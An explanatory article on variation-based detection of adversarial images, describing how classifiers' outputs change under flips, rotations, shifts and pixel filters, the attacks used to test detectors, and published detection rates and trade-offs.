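# Detecting adversarial images by how much a model's output changes under rotation, flip and shift

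## Adversarial images and the idea of checking a prediction twice

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered slightly to make the classifier return a wrong label. The change is often too small for a person to notice. A clean image is one that no attacker has altered, though the classifier may still mislabel it.

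Variation-based detection tries to detect adversarial images by running the classifier on the image as received and on a rotated, flipped or shifted copy, then comparing the two outputs. A large difference suggests that the image is adversarial, because these transformations often change the wrong prediction on an adversarial image but usually don't change the prediction on a clean one.

### What a classifier computes

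An image enters the network as a list of numbers, one for each pixel in each colour channel. The network's layers turn this list into features, and the last list of features before the class scores is called the embedding. The final layer typically computes one weighted sum of the embedding per class, and these raw scores are the logits, written Z(x) for an image x. Logits can take any value, so softmax converts them into probabilities F(x) by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit.

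A toy classifier has three classes (cat, dog and fox) and an embedding of two numbers, where a real one has hundreds or thousands. A photo of a cat has the embedding (2, 1). The weights are (2, 0) for cat, (1, 0.5) for dog and (0, 0.5) for fox, so the logits are 4.0, 2.5 and 0.5, which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.80, 0.18 and 0.02. The margin is the highest logit minus the second highest, here 1.5. It determines the ratio between the top two probabilities, so cat is e to the power 1.5, or about 4.5, times as probable as dog.

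Shifting the photo by a pixel might change the logits slightly, to 3.8, 2.6 and 0.5. The displacement is the change in the logit vector, here (−0.2, 0.1, 0). The label can change only if the displacement raises another class's logit, relative to the winner's, by at least the margin.

### How attackers make adversarial images

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, credit Christian Szegedy and colleagues with first pointing out adversarial examples in image classification. They distinguish targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong label, from untargeted attacks, which accept any wrong label. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio note in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) that classifiers get adversarial images wrong far more often than images with random noise, even when the noise is much larger than the adversarial change.

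The attacker's advantage comes from choosing the direction of every small change. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) show this for a score that is a weighted sum of n pixel values. If the weights have average size m, and the attacker moves every value by ε in the direction that helps, the score changes by ε·m·n. Each change is tiny, but n is large. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values, so with m = 0.01 and ε = 2/255 the score moves by almost 12, against a margin of 1.5 in the toy example. Goodfellow and his co-authors argue that real networks, though not weighted sums, behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

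ε is the attack budget. An 8-bit image stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and many programs divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. A budget of 2/255 lets the attacker change each value by at most two steps, so 120 can become anything from 118 to 122. The attacker may change every value at once, each within this limit. This is a bound on the L∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single value. The other common measure is the L2, or Euclidean, distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes over the whole image. Carlini and Wagner warn that no such distance matches human perception perfectly. Kurakin and colleagues kept ε to 16/255 or less in most of their experiments, because people see a change of that size as slight noise, if they see it at all.

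Tests of detectors often use the same four attacks. Three of them use the gradient of the loss J(x, y). The loss grows as the classifier gives less probability to y, the correct class of image x. The gradient shows, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering that value increases the loss.

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step of full size: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y)).
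- The basic iterative method (BIM), from Kurakin and colleagues, takes many small steps, recomputes the gradient after each, and clips the result so that no value strays more than ε from the original.
- Projected gradient descent (PGD) is essentially the same loop, with a projection back into the allowed set after each step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted it from many random points within the budget.
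- The Carlini-Wagner attack has no fixed budget in its usual L2 form. It searches for the smallest change that puts the target class ahead.

The attacker chooses how far the wrong class must lead, and this choice matters a good deal for detection. *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Effect of Image Transformation in Adversarial Detection* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes the attack as minimising the size of the change plus a constant times max(highest other logit − target logit, −κ). The second term falls until the target logit leads by κ, so κ, called the confidence, sets the margin for the wrong label. At κ = 0, the term stops falling once the target logit matches the highest other logit, which leaves the image at the boundary between two labels. At κ = 20, the wrong class ends up nearly 500 million times as probable as the next most probable class.

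The iterated version of FGSM was also stronger than the single-step version when Tian, Yang and Cai (2018) ran both with ε = 0.1 in *Detecting Adversarial Examples through Image Transformation*. Single-step FGSM succeeded on 17.5% of images and the iterated version on 92.7%.

### Adversarial images that stop working

The first measurements of how well adversarial images survive a transformation came from research on attacks rather than detection. Kurakin and colleagues wanted to know whether an attack would still work through a camera. They printed clean and adversarial images on office paper, photographed the pages with a phone, cropped the pictures out and classified them again. Among images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, they measured the share that it labelled correctly again once transformed, which they called the destruction rate. At a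 budget of 16/255, on randomly chosen images, the rate was 12.5% for FGSM, 40.4% for BIM and 72.2% for a variant of BIM that aims at the class the network considers least likely. The same process lowered accuracy on the clean images by between five and nine percentage points. Kurakin and colleagues concluded that physical attacks are possible, since many adversarial images kept their effect. Their results also show that the same process affects clean and adversarial images differently.

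Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) were more optimistic in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*. They attacked pictures of stop signs, printed them, and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres away. For the iterated attack on YOLO, a program that finds objects in a scene, the destruction rate rose from 32% at 0.5 metres to 86% at 1.5 metres. They inferred that a car approaching an altered sign would identify it correctly in most frames.

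Those two numbers make the result look clearer than it is. YOLO found only 28% of the clean signs at the longer distance, so there were few detections to destroy or restore. When Lu and colleagues attacked a traffic-sign classifier with FGSM, the rate fell from 70% to 22% instead of rising. Changing the viewing angle is closest to what a rotation does, but the evidence on it comes from what they call a "simple experiment". YOLO mistook a perturbed stop sign for a toilet from one angle, at about 20 centimetres, and recognised it as a stop sign from the other angles.

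The same year, *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) countered with a method for building adversarial images, and even solid objects, that keep their effect across a chosen range of viewpoints. Ordinary attacks tend to lose their effect when the view changes, but an attacker who plans for the change can prevent this.

A detector only needs the model's output to change when the image is altered, whereas Lu and colleagues needed the correct label to come back. Tian and colleagues make this point in defence of their own method. Researchers were using altered copies for detection from 2017 on. *Feature Squeezing*, an early example, came out a few months before the stop-sign paper. As Liu and colleagues describe it, that detector compares the prediction on an image with the prediction on a copy that has fewer colour levels or smoothed pixels. Tian and colleagues then used rotation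 and shifting, which they compared to the way a person who cannot make out a picture turns it or looks from another side.

### The general detector

Choose a transformation t and a distance d between two outputs of the classifier. The variation score of an image x is

s(x) = d(F(x), F(t(x))),

and the detector flags x if s(x) exceeds a threshold τ. The toy classifier shows the calculation. Suppose an attacker has altered the cat photo so that the label becomes dog, and the detector shifts each image by one pixel. The figures are invented.

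| Image | Logits (cat, dog, fox) | Probabilities | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4.0, 2.5, 0.5 | 0.80, 0.18, 0.02 | cat |
| Clean, shifted | 3.8, 2.6, 0.5 | 0.75, 0.23, 0.03 | cat |
| Adversarial | 2.4, 3.6, 0.6 | 0.22, 0.74, 0.04 | dog |
| Adversarial, shifted | 3.3, 2.9, 0.5 | 0.58, 0.39, 0.04 | cat |

Let d be the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. Then d is 0.10 for the clean image and 0.71 for the adversarial one, so any threshold between these values separates them. The variation gap is the tendency of adversarial images to score higher than clean ones. In this example the label flips back to cat, but a fall in the probability of dog from 0.99 to 0.60 would also raise d, even if the label stayed dog.

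"Variational detector" is another name for the same thing. "Variational" refers to variation in the outputs, much as *Beating Attackers At Their Own Games* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "feature variations". The name is unrelated to variational inference, a statistical technique for approximating probability distributions.

Detectors of this kind have three parts, which vary between published designs. One part is the transformation, which should preserve the label. For example, a cat moved one pixel to the left is still a cat. Liu and colleagues want the transformation to change the prediction on adversarial images significantly and leave the prediction on clean images unchanged. These requirements conflict. As Tian and colleagues increased the angle of rotation, adversarial images lost their effect sooner, but accuracy on clean images also fell.

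Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich (2019), in *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations*, measure the distance between the two outputs with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which multiplies each probability before the transformation by the logarithm of its ratio to the probability after, and adds up the results. In the toy example, the divergence is 0.007 for the clean image and 0.27 for the adversarial one. Bahat and colleagues report that several other distances behave similarly. The comparison can also use logits or embeddings instead of probabilities, because the general formula of Wu and colleagues takes the output of any layer.

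The decision rule can be a single threshold or a small second classifier that has learned from many transformed copies to recognize adversarial images. *Metamorphic Detection of Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning Models With Affine Transformations* (2019) reports that one comparison was not enough for reliable detection, and uses several strengths of the same transformation. Bahat and colleagues did well with a single horizontal flip, so the need for more copies seems to depend on the set-up.

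Each transformed copy requires one forward pass, or complete run of the network. A detector with k transformed copies therefore needs k + 1 passes, while the classifier alone needs one. A detector that uses a single flip needs two passes, and the detector of Tian and colleagues uses 45 versions of each image, including the unaltered original. Neither requires retraining the classifier, and a detector that compares only final outputs does not need access to the classifier's inner layers.

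### Measuring a detector

The false positive rate is the share of clean images that the detector wrongly flags, and the detection rate is the share of adversarial images that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. Even at a false positive rate of 1%, a service that receives a million clean images a day would flag 10,000 of them.

Researchers use the AUROC to compare detectors without fixing a threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false positive rate, and it equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 means chance performance, and anything below 0.5 means clean images tend to score higher.

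Two detectors with the same AUROC can catch very different shares of attacks at a given false positive rate. Suppose one detector scores 90% of adversarial images above every clean image and the other 10% below every clean image. Its AUROC is 0.9, and it catches 90% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. Suppose a second detector has the same AUROC, but its clean and adversarial scores follow normal distributions with equal variance. It catches about 30% of attacks at the same false positive rate.

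The results also depend on which images are tested. Any of the gradient attacks can fail, and Kurakin and colleagues call every image that an attack produces adversarial, whether or not the classifier gets it wrong. Tian and colleagues discard failed attacks, as well as clean images that the classifier gets wrong. That is reasonable for studying attacks, but a deployed detector would also have to handle those clean images.

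### What the attacker knows

An oblivious attacker knows the classifier, including its weights, but does not take the detector into account. The attacks described above are oblivious in their standard form, since they only try to change the label. A detector-aware attacker knows both the classifier and the detector, and looks for an image that gets both the wrong label and a low variation score. A detector that does very well against oblivious attackers can still fail against detector-aware ones.

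The literature has no settled names for attackers who know about the detector and those who don't. Bahat and colleagues call the two cases "known detector" and "unknown detector", and treat both as white-box because the attacker has full access to the classifier. Tian and colleagues reserve "white-box" for attackers who also know the detector. This difference leads to mix-ups. Liu and colleagues credit the rotation-based detector of Tian and colleagues with nearly 99% accuracy in the white-box setting, but Tian and colleagues report that figure for oblivious attacks, in which the attacker doesn't know about the detector. They report about 70% against attackers who knew the detector, with random rotation angles added as a defence.

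## Which transformations are used and what they do to an image

The choice of transformation largely determines what a variation-based detector can catch. Liu and colleagues sort transformations into two groups. Topological transformations, such as shifts, flips, rotations, shears and changes of scale, move pixels to new positions. Pixel modifications leave every pixel in place and change its value, for example by adding noise, smoothing, storing fewer bits per colour or filtering out fine detail. Nesti, Biondi and Buttazzo (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples by Input Transformations, Defense Perturbations, and Voting*, have nearly the same first group but split the second into changes of appearance (blur, brightness, contrast) and a "special" group for noise and bit reduction. The two kinds of transformation overlap, because most ways of moving pixels also change their values.

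### Moving pixels

Let (u, v) be the position of a pixel, measured from the centre of the image. Each geometric transformation moves that pixel to a new position.

| Transformation | New position | Effect at the border |
|---|---|---|
| Shift by (α, β) | (u + α, v + β) | A strip leaves the frame on one side, and an empty strip appears on the other |
| Horizontal flip | (−u, v) | None |
| Rotation by angle θ | (u cos θ − v sin θ, u sin θ + v cos θ) | Corners leave the frame and empty wedges appear |
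| Shear by a | (u + a·v, v) | Rows slide sideways, with empty triangles at the sides |
| Zoom by s | (s·u, s·v) | For s above 1 the edges leave the frame; for s below 1 an empty margin surrounds the picture |

A shear with a = 0.3 moves the top and bottom rows of a 224 by 224 pixel image about 34 pixels each, in opposite directions.

Rotating or shifting an image leaves empty areas, and the simplest way to fill them is with black. Another option is a cyclic shift, in which pixels that leave on one side come back on the other. If the original picture is larger than the classifier's input, the program can instead take a second crop one pixel over, which leaves no empty area. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, shifted small images cyclically and took shifted crops from larger photographs. These choices can affect a detector's score, because the model's output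 may change in response to a black wedge in the corner rather than to the rotation itself.

Flips and whole-pixel shifts only rearrange existing values. The other transformations usually require values at points between pixels, which the program calculates by interpolation. Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies the closest original pixel. Bilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of the four closest, which smooths the image. Suppose an attacker has added +2 and −2 to alternating pixels along a row. A one-pixel shift moves this pattern without weakening it, but a half-pixel shift with bilinear interpolation averages neighbouring values, so the pattern cancels to zero. Real adversarial changes are less regular, but any fine detail in them weakens in the same way. Two detectors that both rotate an image by 10 degrees may therefore affect the attacker's changes differently if they use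 different interpolation methods.

The zoom that Liu and colleagues test is in practice a filter that removes fine detail, although it is grouped with the geometric transformations. At the 0.8 setting, they shrink the image to 0.8 times its size and then enlarge it by 1.25, which returns the object to its original size. The only lasting change is the loss from resampling twice.

### Changing pixel values in place

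Additive noise changes each pixel by a random amount. Gaussian noise draws these amounts from a normal distribution, while salt-and-pepper noise turns scattered pixels white or black. Smoothing replaces each pixel with a summary of its neighbourhood, such as the average, median, maximum or minimum of a 3 by 3 window.

Reducing the bits per colour rounds values to a coarser scale. For a value between 0 and 1, the program multiplies by 2^i − 1, rounds to a whole number, and divides by 2^i − 1 again, where i is the number of bits to keep. Four bits leave 16 levels. On the usual 0-to-255 scale, every value from 118 to 122 becomes 119, so rounding erases any change that an attacker limited to changes of 2/255 could make to a pixel of value 120. Rounding can also enlarge a change near the boundary between two levels. For example, 127 becomes 119 and 128 becomes 136, so a difference of 1 grows to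 17.

JPEG compression represents each block of 8 by 8 pixels as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and stores the fine ones less precisely. Feature-filter, another method that Liu and colleagues test, discards the finest patterns and keeps a chosen share of the coarse ones. Both are based on the idea that many attacks make their changes in fine detail that people don't notice.

### When the correct label changes too

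Rotating or flipping an image can change its correct label. A handwritten 6 turned upside down is a 9, a mirrored b is a d, and a mirrored left-turn sign is a right-turn sign. A mirrored chest X-ray shows the heart on the wrong side, which would be a rare and important finding in a real patient. A good classifier should change its answer in these cases, so a detector that compares the answers before and after the transformation would flag a clean image as adversarial.

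Whether an image keeps its label depends on the classes as well as the transformation. Mirroring is safe for telling cats from dogs, but not for reading text. The strength of the transformation also matters, since a 6 tilted by 10 degrees is still a 6.

Checks that transformations preserve an image's class can be limited. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) gave 360 transformed images and 60 untouched controls to a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures. The model assigned all 420 images to their original class. Kalita and Singh used no human raters, and they left their only medical dataset out of the check, although it is the one where it is hardest to tell whether the class is preserved.

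A transformation that preserves an image's label may still be unsuitable for detection. A person easily recognises an upside-down dog, but a classifier trained on upright photographs may not. Liu and colleagues measured the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between a model's outputs on clean photographs before and after a flip. It was 0.056 for a horizontal flip and 1.352 for a vertical one. At their chosen thresholds, detection wrongly flagged 12% of clean images with the horizontal flip and 43% with the vertical flip.

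### How often a small shift changes a clean prediction

Convolutional networks, the standard design for image classifiers through the 2010s, apply the same small filters across the whole image. Many researchers assumed that this kept an object's position from affecting the output. On that assumption, a one-pixel shift should be the transformation least likely to change the output.

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, found that shifting an image by one pixel can change the label a network gives it. They moved or resized 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes, by a single pixel. With two crops one pixel apart, the top label changed for 5% to 14% of images on three widely used networks (VGG16, ResNet50 and DenseNet121). When they shrank the photograph and placed it on a black background,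 a one-pixel move changed the label for 11% to 29% of images. Rates also varied between trained versions of the same design. In the crop test, one ResNet50 changed its label for 6.1% of images and another for 14%.

The black border isn't the main reason for the higher figures. Azulay and Weiss varied the size of the embedded picture and found that the rate fell from about 30% to about 10% as the picture approached the size the network expects. They also scored each photograph by its similarity to the training images. The chance of a label change was close to zero for the most typical photographs and approached 30% for the least typical, such as a dog at a distance among other objects. A shift-based detector would therefore probably raise most of its false alarms on oddly framed pictures.

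The cause is downsampling, in which a network keeps only some of its values to save computation. In Zhang's example, keeping the larger value of each successive pair in the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 gives 0, 1, 0, 1. Shifting the row by one place changes the result to 1, 1, 1, 1, so the next layer receives something quite different. Networks downsample several times. In one network that Azulay and Weiss tested, the combined downsampling factor is 60 in each direction, so they expect exact invariance for only one shift in 3,600.

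Zhang's remedy, anti-aliasing, blurs the values before dropping any. The two rows in the example then become 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, which are much closer together. He tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel images in ten classes. An ordinary VGG network gave two random shifts of the same image the same label 88.1% of the time. Training it on shifted copies raised the figure to 96.6%, and also adding his strongest blur raised it to 98.8%.

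Anti-aliasing helped less on larger photographs, making ResNet50's labels on ImageNet about two percentage points more consistent under shifts. On short clips in which a photograph gradually becomes noisier, blurrier or more tilted, it reduced how often the network changed its label between frames from 7.9% to 6.9%. Azulay and Weiss tested anti-aliased networks on shrunken pictures and found that the label still changed in about 15% of cases. They attribute this to the nonlinear steps after the blur, which can put fine detail back.

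Programs that locate objects as well as name them also have this problem. *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection* (Manfredi and Wang, 2020) tested three of them, using either the best or the worst one-pixel shift for each image. The two choices differed by 5.1 to 8.1 points on a standard accuracy score that runs from 0 to 100. A random shift would matter less, since this range compares the best and worst cases.

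Shifting an image can also change the output of vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. In tests reported in *Alias-Free ViT* (2025), a transformer named XCiT-Small kept its label under 91.4% of random whole-pixel cyclic shifts and 89.8% of half-pixel ones. Its ordinary accuracy was 82.0%, but only 70.9% of images stayed correct under the worst whole-pixel shift. A redesigned version kept its label under more than 99% of random shifts of both kinds. Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, had already reached 100% consistency for convolutional networks by changing which values the downsampling step keeps. Applied to XCiT-Small, that approach gives 100% consistency for whole-pixel shifts but 94.0% for half-pixel ones. If a network is exactly invariant to a transformation, that transformation can't be used for detection,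 because every image, clean or adversarial, gets a variation score of zero.

### Other mild transformations

Kalita and Singh measured the effect of six mild transformations on clean images from four datasets. CIFAR-10 and STL-10 contain everyday objects and animals, Intel-Scene contains landscapes and buildings, and OCTMNIST contains retinal scans. They classified the images with four convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet, with a new final layer for each dataset. The pixel distance in the table is the average L2 distance at the network's input, and the other columns give the share of predictions that changed.

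| Transformation | Pixel distance, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | Intel-Scene | OCTMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 2° | 15.2 | 9.8% | 3.6% | 5.2% | 0.0% |
| Brightness × 1.1 | 19.1 | 2.8% | 0.9% | 1.2% | 3.7% |
| Gaussian noise | 2.6 | 6.1% | 1.8% | 2.0% | 21.9% |
| Contrast × 1.1 | 7.6 | 2.5% | 0.7% | 1.1% | 3.6% |
| Slight blur | 5.5 | 9.1% | 2.2% | 2.5% | 14.9% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 9.3 | 21.7% | 5.1% | 3.2% | 2.3% |

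How much a transformation changes the pixels is a poor guide to how many predictions it changes. On CIFAR-10, JPEG compression changes the pixels half as much as the brightness change does but alters nearly eight times as many predictions. A transformation that changes few predictions on one dataset may also change many on another. Gaussian noise of the same strength changes 1.8% of predictions on STL-10 and 21.9% on the retinal scans.

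The zero for rotation on OCTMNIST is an artefact of the scans' low resolution. Kalita and Singh rotate each image at its original size, only 28 by 28 pixels, with nearest-neighbour interpolation. A 2-degree turn about the centre moves even a corner pixel by less than half a pixel along either axis, so every position rounds back to where it started and the image does not change. A detector using that rotation would give every scan a score of zero.

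By the same arithmetic, the central 28 by 28 block of a CIFAR-10 image also stays the same. Only the two outermost rows and columns on each side can change, and that was enough to alter almost one prediction in ten.

Vision transformers changed their predictions less often than convolutional networks on some of these datasets. On CIFAR-10, three vision transformers kept the same label in 94% to 96% of cases, averaged over the six transformations, compared with 90% to 93% for the convolutional networks. The vision transformers were also more accurate to begin with, which may account for part of the difference. On Intel-Scene, the ranges for the two types of model overlap.

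### Why stronger is not always better

Stronger transformations are better at disturbing a model's predictions on adversarial images, but they also disturb more of its predictions on clean ones. Nesti and colleagues applied transformations to 10,000 ImageNet photographs, including rotations of up to 25 degrees and shifts of up to 45 pixels, and they call the resulting loss of accuracy a major drawback of the approach.

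In measurements by Liu and colleagues, stronger shear detected more adversarial images but also rejected more clean ones. Raising the shear parameter from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the detection rate for BIM, the iterated gradient attack, from 26% to 71%, but reduced the share of clean images that passed from 85% to 72%. The average divergence grew more than ninefold for both kinds of image, so stronger shear did not make BIM images stand out more in relative terms. Similarly, increasing rotation from 10 to 30 degrees raised BIM detection from 52% to 79% and lowered the clean pass rate from 87% to 73%.

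Detection stops improving once the shift reaches a few pixels. A diagonal shift of three pixels caught 44% of BIM images, while a shift of nine pixels caught 41% and passed slightly fewer clean images.

Kalita and Singh found a similar drawback in the related task of using a prediction's stability to tell correct predictions on clean images from wrong ones. They applied all six of their transformations at five strengths. The AUROC fell from 0.903 at the mildest setting to 0.755 at the strongest. When they used a separate set of images to choose the strength, they selected the mildest setting in 40 of 42 runs.

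### Single transformations against three attacks

Liu and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons on Inception V3, an ImageNet classifier. They started from 1,800 clean images and made 600 adversarial images with each of three attacks: Carlini-Wagner, FGSM and BIM. They set aside 360 clean images and 120 from each attack for testing, and used the rest to choose the threshold for each transformation that gave the highest product of the detection rate and the share of clean images passed. The table shows a selection of their results.

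| Transformation | Carlini-Wagner detected | FGSM detected | BIM detected | Clean images passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal shift, 1 pixel | 100% | 78% | 32% | 91% |
| Horizontal flip | 99% | 80% | 41% | 88% |
| Vertical flip | 93% | 77% | 65% | 57% |
| Rotation, −10° | 96% | 74% | 58% | 90% |
| Rotation, −30° | 90% | 83% | 78% | 75% |
| Shear, 0.3 | 98% | 78% | 52% | 83% |
| Zoom, 0.8 | 100% | 73% | 22% | 89% |
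| Zoom, 1.2 | 100% | 75% | 8% | 89% |
| Gaussian noise | 98% | 45% | 44% | 71% |
| Median filter | 99% | 77% | 53% | 88% |
| Minimum filter | 91% | 70% | 90% | 83% |
| 4 bits per colour | 100% | 41% | 9% | 67% |
| Feature-filter, 0.7 | 99% | 82% | 13% | 84% |

Every transformation except Poisson noise detected the Carlini-Wagner images. Poisson noise, whose strength normally depends on brightness, detected none of them, and its average divergence on them was 0. Since every other transformation affected these images, a fault in the set-up seems more likely than a real insensitivity to this noise.

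The transformations differ much more in how well they detect BIM images. Reducing the bits per colour misses more than nine in ten of them, and the best zoom setting misses nearly eight in ten. The zoom results are close to those of Feature-filter, as expected if shrinking and re-enlarging an image mainly removes fine detail.

Liu and colleagues conclude that no single transformation detects all the attacks. Their figures support this in the sense that none reaches 90% on all three, since FGSM detection never exceeds 87%. They also judge geometric transformations to be more effective than pixel modifications in most cases, especially against BIM, but their BIM results don't support this. The minimum and maximum filters detect BIM best, at 90% and 88%. The best geometric transformation, a 30-degree rotation, detects 79% and also passes fewer clean images than either filter.

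The rows are not strictly comparable, because each has its own threshold and so its own false positive rate, from 9% for the one-pixel shift to 43% for the vertical flip. With 120 test images per attack, a detection rate near 75% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so small differences between rows could be due to chance. FGSM and BIM had an attack budget of 0.1, or about 25/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. Liu and colleagues describe this as low, but it is well above the 16/255 that Kurakin and colleagues mostly stayed within.

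The maximum filter had the highest AUROC of any single transformation, at 0.90, and reduction to 6 bits had the lowest, at 0.58. AUROC does not depend on the threshold. Because different transformations miss different attacks, Liu and colleagues combined nine of them in a detector called AdvJudge.

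## Detectors that threshold a single score

The simplest variation-based detectors apply one threshold to the variation score. Bahat and colleagues do this with a single mirrored copy. Others use different transformations or distances, or combine several copies. These choices affect which attacks a detector catches and how many clean images it flags by mistake.

### The mirror-image test

In this version of the general detector, t is a left-right flip and d is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The score is the sum over all classes c of F_c(x) · ln(F_c(x) / F_c(t(x))), where F_c(x) is the probability the model assigns to class c for image x.

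Suppose a classifier with three classes gives an image the probabilities (0.90, 0.08, 0.02). If the image is clean, its mirror image might get (0.86, 0.11, 0.03). The three classes contribute 0.0409, −0.0255 and −0.0081, which add up to a score of about 0.007. If the image is adversarial and the flip undoes the attack, the mirror image might get (0.15, 0.80, 0.05). The contributions are then 1.61, −0.18 and −0.02, and the score is 1.41.

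| Output on the mirror image | Kullback-Leibler divergence | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|
| (0.86, 0.11, 0.03) | 0.007 | 0.08 |
| (0.15, 0.80, 0.05) | 1.41 | 1.50 |

The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences, and half of it is the amount of probability that moved between classes. Here, 4% moved in the clean case and 75% in the adversarial one. The L1 distance can't exceed 2, whereas the divergence has no upper limit.

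Setting the threshold requires only clean images, so the operator doesn't have to guess which attack an adversary will use. The operator scores a collection of clean images, decides what share of them may be falsely flagged, and sets the threshold so that this share scores above it. With 5,000 clean images and a tolerance of 1%, the threshold lies just below the 50th-highest score. Bahat and colleagues used a 1% false positive rate wherever they needed a fixed threshold.

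### Results against oblivious attackers

Bahat and colleagues tested the detector on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and 5,000 ImageNet images. The table gives the AUROC for untargeted Carlini-Wagner attacks with confidence κ set to 0. Gamma correction changes brightness by raising each pixel value to a power, and the zoom enlarges the image by 5%.

| Transformation | CIFAR-10, basic network | CIFAR-10, ResNet32 | ImageNet, Inception-ResNet-V2 |
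|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal flip | 0.936 | 0.976 | 0.966 |
| Gamma correction, 0.6 | 0.906 | 0.954 | 0.941 |
| Zoom, × 1.05 | 0.932 | 0.974 | 0.964 |

The flip does best in every column, but the zoom is always within 0.004 of it. Targeted attacks on ImageNet were even easier to catch, and the flip test missed only 2% of them at a false positive rate of 1%. The test also worked on classifiers trained partly on flipped images. It flags some clean images that the classifier gets wrong.

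Bahat and colleagues compared the flip test with two older scores. Maximum softmax flags an image if the network's highest class probability is low. The dropout score runs the image through the network dozens of times, with randomly chosen units switched off each time, and flags the image if the outputs disagree. When the attacker raised κ from 0 to 8 on ImageNet, both older scores became much worse, while the AUROC of the flip test stayed close to 1. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC of the older scores fell to about 0.5 or below as κ rose.

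The likely reason is that both older scores are computed only on the image as the attacker left it. At κ = 8, the wrong class is about 3,000 times as probable as the next one, so the highest probability looks like that of an easy clean image. A lead that large also tends to survive the loss of a few units. The flip test runs the network on a mirrored copy as well, which the attacker never optimised. If the network still gives that copy (0.15, 0.80, 0.05), raising the wrong class from 0.90 to 0.999 on the original image increases the score from 1.41 to 1.89. More confidence in the wrong class therefore helps the detector, but only if the mirrored copy loses the wrong label.

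These results are mainly for the Carlini-Wagner attack. Bahat and colleagues also tried PGD and said their method detected it easily, but left out the figures. But Liu and colleagues' flip test missed more than half of the images from BIM, which is nearly the same attack as PGD. Liu and colleagues used a large budget and a different classifier, so both findings may be right, but a near-perfect AUROC on one attack is weak evidence that a detector will work on others.

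### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, call their transformations squeezers and apply several to each image. For colour images, the best combination has three:

- rounding to 5 bits per colour
- a median filter with a 2 by 2 window
- non-local means, which finds similar patches across a wide area of the image and averages them

The detector computes the L1 distance for each copy and keeps the largest. Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that at most 5% of the clean images in one half of their data exceeded it, then measured detection on the other half.

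Xu and colleagues used 100 images per attack. The attacks included three versions of Carlini-Wagner, which measure the size of the change by L∞, L2 and L0 (the number of altered pixels) respectively. DeepFool looks for the smallest L2 change that alters the label, and JSMA changes a few pixels by a lot. Where the table gives a range, they ran the attack with two different target classes.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, detected | ImageNet, detected |
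|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 21% | 43% |
| BIM | 55% | 64% |
| DeepFool | 77% | 79% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L∞ | 98–100% | 98–100% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 100% | 92–100% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L0 | 98–100% | 98–100% |
| JSMA | 84–89% | not run |
| All attacks | 84.5% | 85.9% |
| Clean images wrongly flagged | 4.9% | 8.3% |

The overall rates depend heavily on the mix of attacks. Carlini-Wagner accounts for six of the eleven attacks on CIFAR-10 and six of the nine on ImageNet, so a test with equal numbers of FGSM, BIM and Carlini-Wagner images would give a much lower average. On MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, the detector used only two squeezers, the median filter and a rule that turns every pixel black or white. It caught 98% of adversarial images and wrongly flagged 4% of clean ones.

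Xu and colleagues were surprised that the older, simpler attacks, FGSM and BIM, were the hardest to detect. They suspected that these attacks make larger changes, which mild squeezing can't undo, but their measurements don't support this for BIM. On both colour datasets, BIM changed images less, in both L∞ and L2, than the L∞ Carlini-Wagner attack aimed at the least likely class, yet the detector caught every image from the Carlini-Wagner attack.

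The detector also flagged 20% to 25% of failed attacks, several times the rate for clean images. Xu and colleagues consider this useful because an attacker who needs many attempts may be detected before one succeeds.

### Repeated small rotations

In *Metamorphic Detection of Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning Models With Affine Transformations*, Mekala, Magnusson and colleagues track how a single probability changes under many small transformations. The word "metamorphic" comes from metamorphic testing, which checks how a program's output changes when its input changes in a known way, without needing to know the correct output.

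The detector records the predicted label and its probability, then makes 60 copies of the image, rotated in 0.5-degree steps from 0.5 to 30 degrees. For each copy, it measures how much the probability of the original label changes. Each angle has its own cutoff, equal to the mean change on clean images plus 1.5 standard deviations. The detector flags the image if the change at any angle exceeds that angle's cutoff.

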